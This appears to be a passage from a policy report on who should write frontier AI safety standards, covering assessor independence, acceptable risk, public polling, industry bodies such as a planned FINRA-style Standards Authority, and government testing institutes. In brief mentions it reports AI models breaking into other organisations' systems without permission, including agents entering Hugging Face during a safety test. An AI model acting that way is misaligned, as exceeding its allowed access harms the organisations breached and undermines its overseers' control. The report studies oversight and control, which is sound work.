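With ten assessors, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Three more assessors like the first ten would lower it only to 0.63, and a thousand more would not bring it below 0.6, because hiring shrinks the 1/*n* part but not the shared part.

Now suppose the company instead adds three outsiders whose errors are unrelated to the company's or to each other's. The new variance is the sum of everyone's variances and the overlap between each pair, divided by 13 squared, or 169. The ten company assessors contribute 10 for their own variances and 90 × 0.6 = 54 for their overlaps. Three equally accurate outsiders contribute only 3.

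| Who makes the assessment | Calculation | Variance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten company assessors | (10 + 54) / 100 | 0.64 |
| Thirteen company assessors | (13 + 93.6) / 169 | 0.63 |
| Ten company assessors and three independent outsiders | (10 + 54 + 3) / 169 | 0.40 |
| The same, but each outsider has a variance of 4 | (10 + 54 + 12) / 169 | 0.45 |
| The same, but outsiders have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with company assessors | (10 + 54 + 3 + 18) / 169 | 0.50 |

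The outsiders help even when they are much less accurate than the company's own assessors. In this example, each outsider's variance could rise to about 14 before three more company assessors became the better choice. The outsiders help because they make different mistakes from the company's staff. Having no profit motive does not guarantee this, since a professor who spent ten years at the company may think exactly as its staff do.

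The last row of the table shows what can happen when outsiders can't examine the model and have to rely on the company's own documents, inheriting any errors in them. At a correlation of 0.3 with the company's assessors, the outsiders reduce the variance to 0.50 instead of 0.40. At a correlation of 0.6, both with the company's assessors and among themselves, they would be no more use than three extra employees. Poor access would probably also make their estimates less accurate.

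The calculation also assumes that nobody consistently overstates or understates the danger. If each outsider overstated it by 2 every time, the group's average squared error would be about 0.61, which would wipe out most of the improvement. Outsiders who exaggerate could still be useful if the company's staff tend to understate the danger.

Real committees rarely take an average, either. Members argue, and may defer to whoever seems to know most about the technology, often the company's representative. But a single person who spots an overlooked danger can be worth more than an average suggests. If there is a 50% chance that all ten company assessors miss a danger, and three outsiders each have an independent 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that everyone misses it falls to 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. All of these figures are assumptions. Stelling and colleagues found gaps in most of the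 frameworks, which suggests that developers' errors are somewhat correlated, but nobody could derive a figure like 0.6 from those gaps.

### Acceptable risk is a value judgement

Assessors can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose they correctly estimate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an accident that kills 1,000 people, which averages out at one death every ten years, and that doctors will use it to save five lives a year. One assessor may want to release the model because it saves far more people than it kills. Another may object because patients get the benefit while bystanders bear the risk, or because she cares more about avoiding a disaster than improving an average. No further testing could settle their disagreement.

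A safety standard has to settle how much risk is acceptable. In conventional risk management, people make this choice at the planning stage, before they analyse any particular danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as the step that determines which harms get most attention, which groups take part and how much risk is acceptable. One of its examples of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. An engineer can work out how to meet that goal, but can't use engineering to show that it is better than a stricter or looser one.

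AI developers now mostly make this choice themselves, and they seldom state it in a form that others can check. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company that sets no explicit limit still accepts some risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders will struggle to tell how much. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

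Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been more open about the trade-off. He told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman's view is not unreasonable in itself. People accept some road deaths because driving is useful, and a standard that allowed no risk would allow no AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and objects to who is deciding, since nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

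This doesn't mean that experts should stay out of the decision. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how much of the future debate about AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values. In the survey, which their university and several foundations funded, people gave an average of 57% to science and 42% to values. That fits an arrangement in which experts estimate the risks and a wider group decides which ones are worth taking. In practice the two jobs are harder to separate, because experts also make value judgements when they choose which harms to measure.

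### Where a standard gets its legitimacy

The consent argument rests on the all-affected principle from political theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies it to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place, and argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on how these systems use data, what goals they pursue and how people can seek redress.

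The principle cannot be applied literally to frontier AI. A widely used model may affect almost everyone on Earth. Who is affected also depends partly on what the drafters decide, so nobody could list the voters in advance. Under a weaker, more practical version, people should have more influence the more they stand to lose, and someone should at least present their interests to the drafters.

Even the weaker version assumes that participation makes a standard legitimate, so that people should accept it because they, or someone speaking for them, helped to write it. But people also accept rules because the rules work. Hardly any airline passengers have helped to write aviation rules, and most are content with them because crashes are rare. If legitimacy comes from results, AI standards should be written by whoever would write the most effective ones, and that could conceivably be company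 engineers working alone.

Judging by results requires a track record, though. Other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn. People can check within a few years whether a standard has reduced discrimination by hiring software, but not whether one is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Participation therefore matters more for catastrophic risks. But ordinary people know least about these risks, which complicates the case for outsiders.

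Participation might also improve the results. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write the principles that govern AI systems, and suggests that citizens who did so might be better at judging particular systems and holding developers to account. However, people whom a company consults and then ignores have not consented to anything, and a fair process can still produce a dangerous rule.

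### The objection that nobody elected them

Even if affected people deserve a say, it isn't obvious that a think tank or a professor should speak for them. The public can't vote out the head of a non-profit as it can a government. If a campaign group gains influence over a standard, people who disagree with the group or have never heard of it may have less say than before. Nobody elected the companies' executives either, as supporters of outside groups sometimes reply, but that shows only that the companies have the same problem.

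A better reply is that outsiders need a mandate only in proportion to their power. A witness in court has to know something relevant, while the judge needs authority to decide the case. An academic who submits test results to an agency is like the witness, because elected officials and their appointees remain free to disagree. A group that votes on the wording of a standard needs a stronger mandate, and a group that could block it would need a much stronger one. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, a group could sue a company but only under existing law, so its power falls between the witness's and the judge's.

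Non-profits also differ in how well they can claim to represent anyone. Members of a trade union usually elect its leaders, while a think tank answers to its board and depends on its funders. Non-profits often disagree, so none can credibly claim to speak for the whole public. A panel of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population might have a better claim than a union or a think tank, although its members would need experts to explain the technical choices.

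Elections are also a limited source of consent to AI standards, because voters choose between whole parties and can't vote separately on how a company should test a model. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). By late September, many candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI, so the midterm elections may have revealed more about voters' views on it.

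*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. On AI, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In the same survey, 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. These results weaken the claim that elected officials speak for the public on AI, but they don't give anyone else the officials' authority, and people who distrust both parties may distrust non-profits too.

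US elections also leave out most of the people whom American AI companies affect, because about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States. Governments elsewhere can regulate the models sold in their countries, but may have little influence on how a company in California builds and tests them. An international consumer or labour organisation could speak for some people outside the United States if it has members among them.

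### What Americans have told pollsters

Polls give a rough idea of whether the public wants outsiders involved. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a nationally representative 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt that works on American technological competitiveness. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own survey for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026). Quinnipiac University's polling institute and two of the university's schools produced *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the Quinnipiac poll's sample size and dates.

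| Survey | Sample | What the pollsters asked about | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults, ±2.8 points | Requiring review of the most powerful systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
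| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults, ±3.5 points | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

People also doubt the companies' motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

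These answers support outside testing more clearly than outside drafting of rules. When Gallup asked who should create the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together; respondents could evidently pick more than one answer. Only 16% thought each company should make its own. Vigers and Lall report no figure for non-profits or academics as rule-makers, so it is unclear how many people would want them in that role.

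Many people also have no settled opinion. Verasight's four answers on independent review ranged from strong support to strong opposition and added up to 100%, so everyone counted in the result took a side. Other Verasight questions let people say they didn't know enough to answer. A third said they did not know enough to judge the motives behind the industry's proposals, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe.

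Survey answers can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's own survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited in June from opt-in online panels. In that survey, 57% preferred banning data centres from their area to having one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred a ban to having one with safety rules. Support for federal oversight of AI stayed between 59% and 78% across eight questions, although those questions also described different policies.

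People seem to keep supporting regulation after hearing the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals they considered for domestic AI regulation.

Polls of this kind can't establish which tests a standard should require or what result should stop a release. They also can't show how people would weigh safety against everything else they want from AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but as Claims Journal observes, it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a safety body that they will fund themselves, and the people who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent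 standards might disagree about whether its rules would count as independent.

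## How AI companies set standards for themselves

AI developers have four advantages in writing standards that other groups mostly lack: access to unreleased models, engineering knowledge, money and speed. An unreleased model runs on its developer's own computers, so its staff can test it for months and retrain it if a test goes badly. Outsiders see it only when the developer lets them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former US government AI officials and a digital policy specialist describe the usual terms: the company decides whether to allow access, asks for a non-disclosure agreement, and decides again for the next release.

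A body funded by AI companies could pay enough to hire people who can test AI models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. The body could also change its tests quickly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that they be revised perhaps every quarter, whereas the European standards bodies published their first harmonised standard more than two years after the AI Act.

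These strengths are most useful for designing tests, such as tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. They give a company no special insight into how many accidents the public should accept.

Companies have pooled some of this knowledge in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and its members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats they discover. The forum and several philanthropic funders also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. This work is useful and helps members compare methods, but the forum does not inspect its members.

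### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

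1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
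4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The passage about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

The four layers describe who should check whom, but they don't define what level of capability is dangerous or what test result should stop a release. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same company. The reports also ultimately go to the company's own directors, since none of the layers involves a regulator or the public. An independent director may ask harder questions than a manager would, but directors of an American company owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders.

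Because the accord is only "morally binding", a company that ignores it risks its reputation and the president's displeasure, but not a fine. The signatories disagreed about what should come next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it is compatible with both views.

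Apart from the president, everyone who signed runs or helps to run a company. No university, non-profit, trade union, consumer group, other government or smaller AI developer signed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the same narrow group could write the details that the accord leaves out.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

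Three of the signatories already had a more ambitious plan. In July 2026, Hassabis had called for an American standards body that would test the most powerful models before release. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He wanted federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

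The White House drafted an executive order for a version of this, but the plan stalled. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a fuller account of that reporting in Chinese, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

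The Authority's main jobs would be to support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The last of these could be the most valuable, because a company that has promised "independent testing" can currently decide for itself what that requires.

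The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted the Authority's tests to supplement the government's, but nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

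The group also disagreed about whom the Authority should cover. It expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could later apply to their models if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and that competitors, especially open-source developers, would have little part in writing its rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

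People outside the three companies might still have some influence. Those under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all of them. An adviser from a non-profit could improve the tests considerably, but would have less power than a board member who votes on the rules.

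The September reports gave no budget. Hassabis had written that industry should provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced a launch by 5 December 2026.

### FINRA and what the Authority would lack

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other investments for customers. It registers the people who work for these firms, writes rules, inspects the firms and punishes those that break its rules or federal securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees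 FINRA.

Brokers can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can close a firm. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and may add to or delete from them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. These legal arrangements make an industry association more like a regulator. The planned Authority would have none of them unless Congress or a federal agency supplied them.

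| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Practically essential for most brokers | No legal duty to join; terms undecided |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves and can change the rules | None |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Membership not announced |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then federal court | Not set out |
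| Funding | Brokerage firms | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |

FINRA's by-laws also limit the industry's power on its board. *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires between 16 and 25 governors, with more public governors than industry governors. According to FINRA, the current board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for industry and one for the chief executive. If the chief executive and just one public governor sided with the industry, it would win a vote by 12 to 10.

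FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but they may have spent their whole careers in the industry. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, found that many had, and that the board seldom included anyone known mainly as an advocate for investors. These lawyers have an interest in a tougher FINRA, but governors' careers are easy to check. An AI body could have the same weakness if its independent seats went to people who had recently left OpenAI or Google.

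FINRA's enforcement record has critics too. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

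Government control over the brokers' self-regulators grew gradually. The Cato Institute traces how the 1934 securities law left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Gaps in the exchanges' self-regulation became clear over time, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions. The companies planning the Authority would start with less government backing than the exchanges had in 1934, because there is currently no government regulator ready to step in if self-regulation fails.

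### What the companies ask of government

Google had earlier proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Industry would fund the body and a federal agency would oversee it. Google cites FINRA and the organisation that sets reliability rules for North American electricity grids as precedents. According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*, the FARO would develop benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department might supervise it.

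The heads of the leading companies seem to agree on much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release and a single American-led system that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. But the companies' policy papers differ on who, if anyone, could stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers.

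| Company | What it asks for | Who could block a release | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A new federal agency that tests frontier models | The agency, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Assessors, whom a random draw could assign |
| Google | An industry-funded FARO under federal supervision | Nobody at their own discretion; developers certify their models to the FARO | Yearly audits, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
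| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses powerful models and the data centres that train them | The regulator, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of licensing |
| OpenAI | A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not addressed | Independent audits under every state law |
| Meta | Government access to partly trained models and to company engineers | Nobody; Meta rejects review before release | None mentioned |

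Google's plan would give the company the most control over the standard, because auditors would check only whether Google followed its own process and could not fail it for having a weak one. Hassabis went further than his employer's paper by proposing that models should eventually have to pass the body's tests. Anthropic's proposal is the strictest of the recent ones. SiliconANGLE reported that Amodei compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aircraft. Microsoft's proposal, from 2023, would also be strict.

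Meta's position is at odds with the accord that Zuckerberg signed. His essay on AI policy does not mention external audits, one of the accord's four layers, and he argues in it that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He may see no contradiction, since an auditor can examine a company's controls without delaying a particular model.

The companies also want different things from the states. OpenAI would let state laws build towards a national standard and would reserve national security and highly technical reviews for the federal government. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state rules unless it is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. Both companies propose legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry, and Anthropic also proposes a 15-day deadline for reporting the theft of model weights. A non-profit that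 wanted either measure would have allies in the industry.

### The case for private rule-making

Competition is the best argument for letting companies make rules together. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* points out that a developer that tests longer than its rivals releases its model later and may lose customers. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company $200 million if its rivals skipped it, but only $20 million if they did it too. Each company might refuse to add the month alone but welcome a rule that required it of everyone. Companies can agree on such a rule much faster than Congress can pass one, and they know which tests would justify the extra month.

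This works only if the rule covers all the important rivals. If the Authority leaves out Meta and many open-source developers at first, its members will still worry about being overtaken. Three companies that agree to delay their products may also violate antitrust law, which is one reason Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability.

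The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed a way to keep the speed of private rule-making while giving government a role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that a public body should license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government could revoke the licence of a private organisation that ignored violations.

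*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes requiring the AI developers covered by the law to buy the services of a private regulator. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license regulators that could achieve them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A government might lack the skill to design a test for deception in a language model but still be able to judge whether a regulator's clients had fewer accidents.

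Competition among regulators could make them lenient, because a developer may prefer the one with the weakest requirements. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the Council on Foreign Relations article gives this as the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluation. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to spot a lax regulator and withdraw its licence. The government could do this for common harms by comparing accident figures, but there are no such figures for unprecedented catastrophes. Under Ball's version, if the private standard turned out to be too weak, some people harmed by misuse of a model would also have lost the chance to sue its developer.

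Private bodies have a good record on technical coordination. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* gives the example of the engineers who agreed on the internet's protocols, but adds that private governance of new technologies has always needed something more, such as the SEC's supervision of FINRA. The internet example may make private rule-making look more effective than it is. Computer owners have a strong reason to follow the shared protocols because a computer that ignores them can't connect to the others, but an AI developer can skip a safety test and still sell its product.

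### Rivals, constitutional limits and legitimacy

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of using their plans to form a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His complaint is partly commercial, since Cohere competes with these companies, but it also describes the classic form of capture.

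The burden on a new company would depend on where the Authority sets the threshold for frontier models. Hassabis would exempt models below it, including those from start-ups and universities. Thomas suggests starting with models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, which only a handful of models on the market did. Anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford some safety tests. The greater danger is that the companies above the threshold could change it to benefit themselves, so Thomas would have the supervising agency set it. He would also give most seats on the board to independent governors, but foreign developers and companies deploying open models would still have to obey the rules without having a vote.

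Government supervision would take away much of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. The Cato Institute explains that American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. An AI body with more power over companies, such as the power to block a product worth billions of dollars, would need more reviews and appeals. A federal appeals court has held that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

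The Cato Institute would therefore divide the work among several private bodies. Each would develop tests for a separate risk, such as cybersecurity or biology, under an agency that already knows the field. Either the government alone could block a model or impose a fine, or a private body could decide to do so, but its decision would take effect only after prompt official review. This division seems sensible, though developers might try to come under whichever body was easiest to satisfy.

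Better supervision and a fairer threshold would still leave open which harms the body should address. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this criticism of the FARO, which would concentrate on threats to national security and public safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, the three specialists warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". That would stop companies from buying influence over the definitions directly, but the foundations or governments that paid instead would have their own priorities.

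Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary rules. But he told Kahn's readers that Hassabis's plan lacked a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory and independent audits of whether companies had met them. The timetable matters more now that the three companies have dropped federal oversight from the plan, because nobody outside them has the power to set a date.

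### How far companies keep their promises

Recent events give some reason to want a date. Basu notes that, on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, similar warnings should reach an independent committee of the board, but they would do so only if managers passed them on or an auditor found out about them.

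Anthropic had promised more than its competitors about releasing new models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Announcing the change openly was better than quietly ignoring the promise. But a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives people little protection when they most need it.

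The most systematic study of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

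A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, and Wang and colleagues couldn't credit work they couldn't see. A company could, however, let an outside auditor inspect its security and publish the verdict without the details. High scores also call for caution. During a safety test in 2026, the year after OpenAI came top of the ranking, a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

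## What governments contribute and which interests influence them

The study of the White House commitments could credit companies only for what they had published. Governments can demand unpublished documents and compel executives to testify, which universities and non-profits cannot do. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. The commission also planned to make top executives testify.

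The FTC's powers cover unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers and were not designed for AI safety. A company that lied about its safeguards would therefore be an obvious target, but one that honestly described a dangerous model might not be.

Governments can also block or delay AI models. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, describes a standing government veto over new models as "already the status quo".

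Third Way also wants intelligence agencies to take part in safety tests because they hold classified information that could change the verdict. For example, a test might show that a model can find flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants, and only an intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is trying to attack those plants. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in the American government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. However, outsiders can't check a verdict that rests on secret evidence.

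Presidents and ministers also answer to voters, which neither Sam Altman nor the head of a think tank does.

### How AI safety institutes get to see a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ask companies for access to their models for safety testing. Neither government routinely uses legal force to get it. If a company agrees, staff test what the model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, and try to get around its safeguards. They tell the company about any weaknesses, and the company decides what to do about them.

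| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money in 2026 | Almost six times as much as CAISI | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | Small team |
| How it gets access to models | Companies agree to give it | Companies agree to give it |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Public record of its findings | Companies' safety documents list some of them | The administration stopped its model reports in June 2026 |

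Part of CAISI's $15 million is a loan. If a good AI engineer earns $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the whole sum would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers, so CAISI depends on people who will work for much less. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is unsurprising given the gap in funding.

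A good result from either institute doesn't certify that a model is safe. AISI considers the science too immature for that and describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. An evaluation can still show that a company's claims are wrong.

Companies have sometimes refused governments access to their models. In 2024, a Commons committee found that the UK's AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The American institute signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (EA Crux Project, *US AISI*).

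Reliance on consent also gives an institute's staff a reason to be tactful, because a company they embarrass may not let them see its next model. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar risk of capture when an inspector visits the same firm for years. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee asked in 2024 for more transparency at AISI and its parent department to guard against regulatory capture. There is no good evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, though the public would probably not know if it had.

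### American policy since January 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Month in 2026 | What happened |
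| --- | --- |
| April | The White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days |
| May | The Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website |
| June | The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models |
| July | CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months |
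| August | The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not publish it |
| September | Six companies signed the White House accord, and the FTC confirmed an inquiry into the industry |
| October | A new presidential task force told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately |
| November | News broke that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office |

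Transformer reported the first three changes and attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily after Fall left. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the center "tiny". By then it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

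A president hostile to one AI company could therefore change who ran the testing body and what it published without asking Congress. In less than two years, the government also went from abolishing a duty to report safety tests to announcing a duty to report incidents. A developer would have had difficulty planning its safety work around American policy.

Expertise seems to have counted for little in the government's largest decision, which was to take Anthropic's model offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

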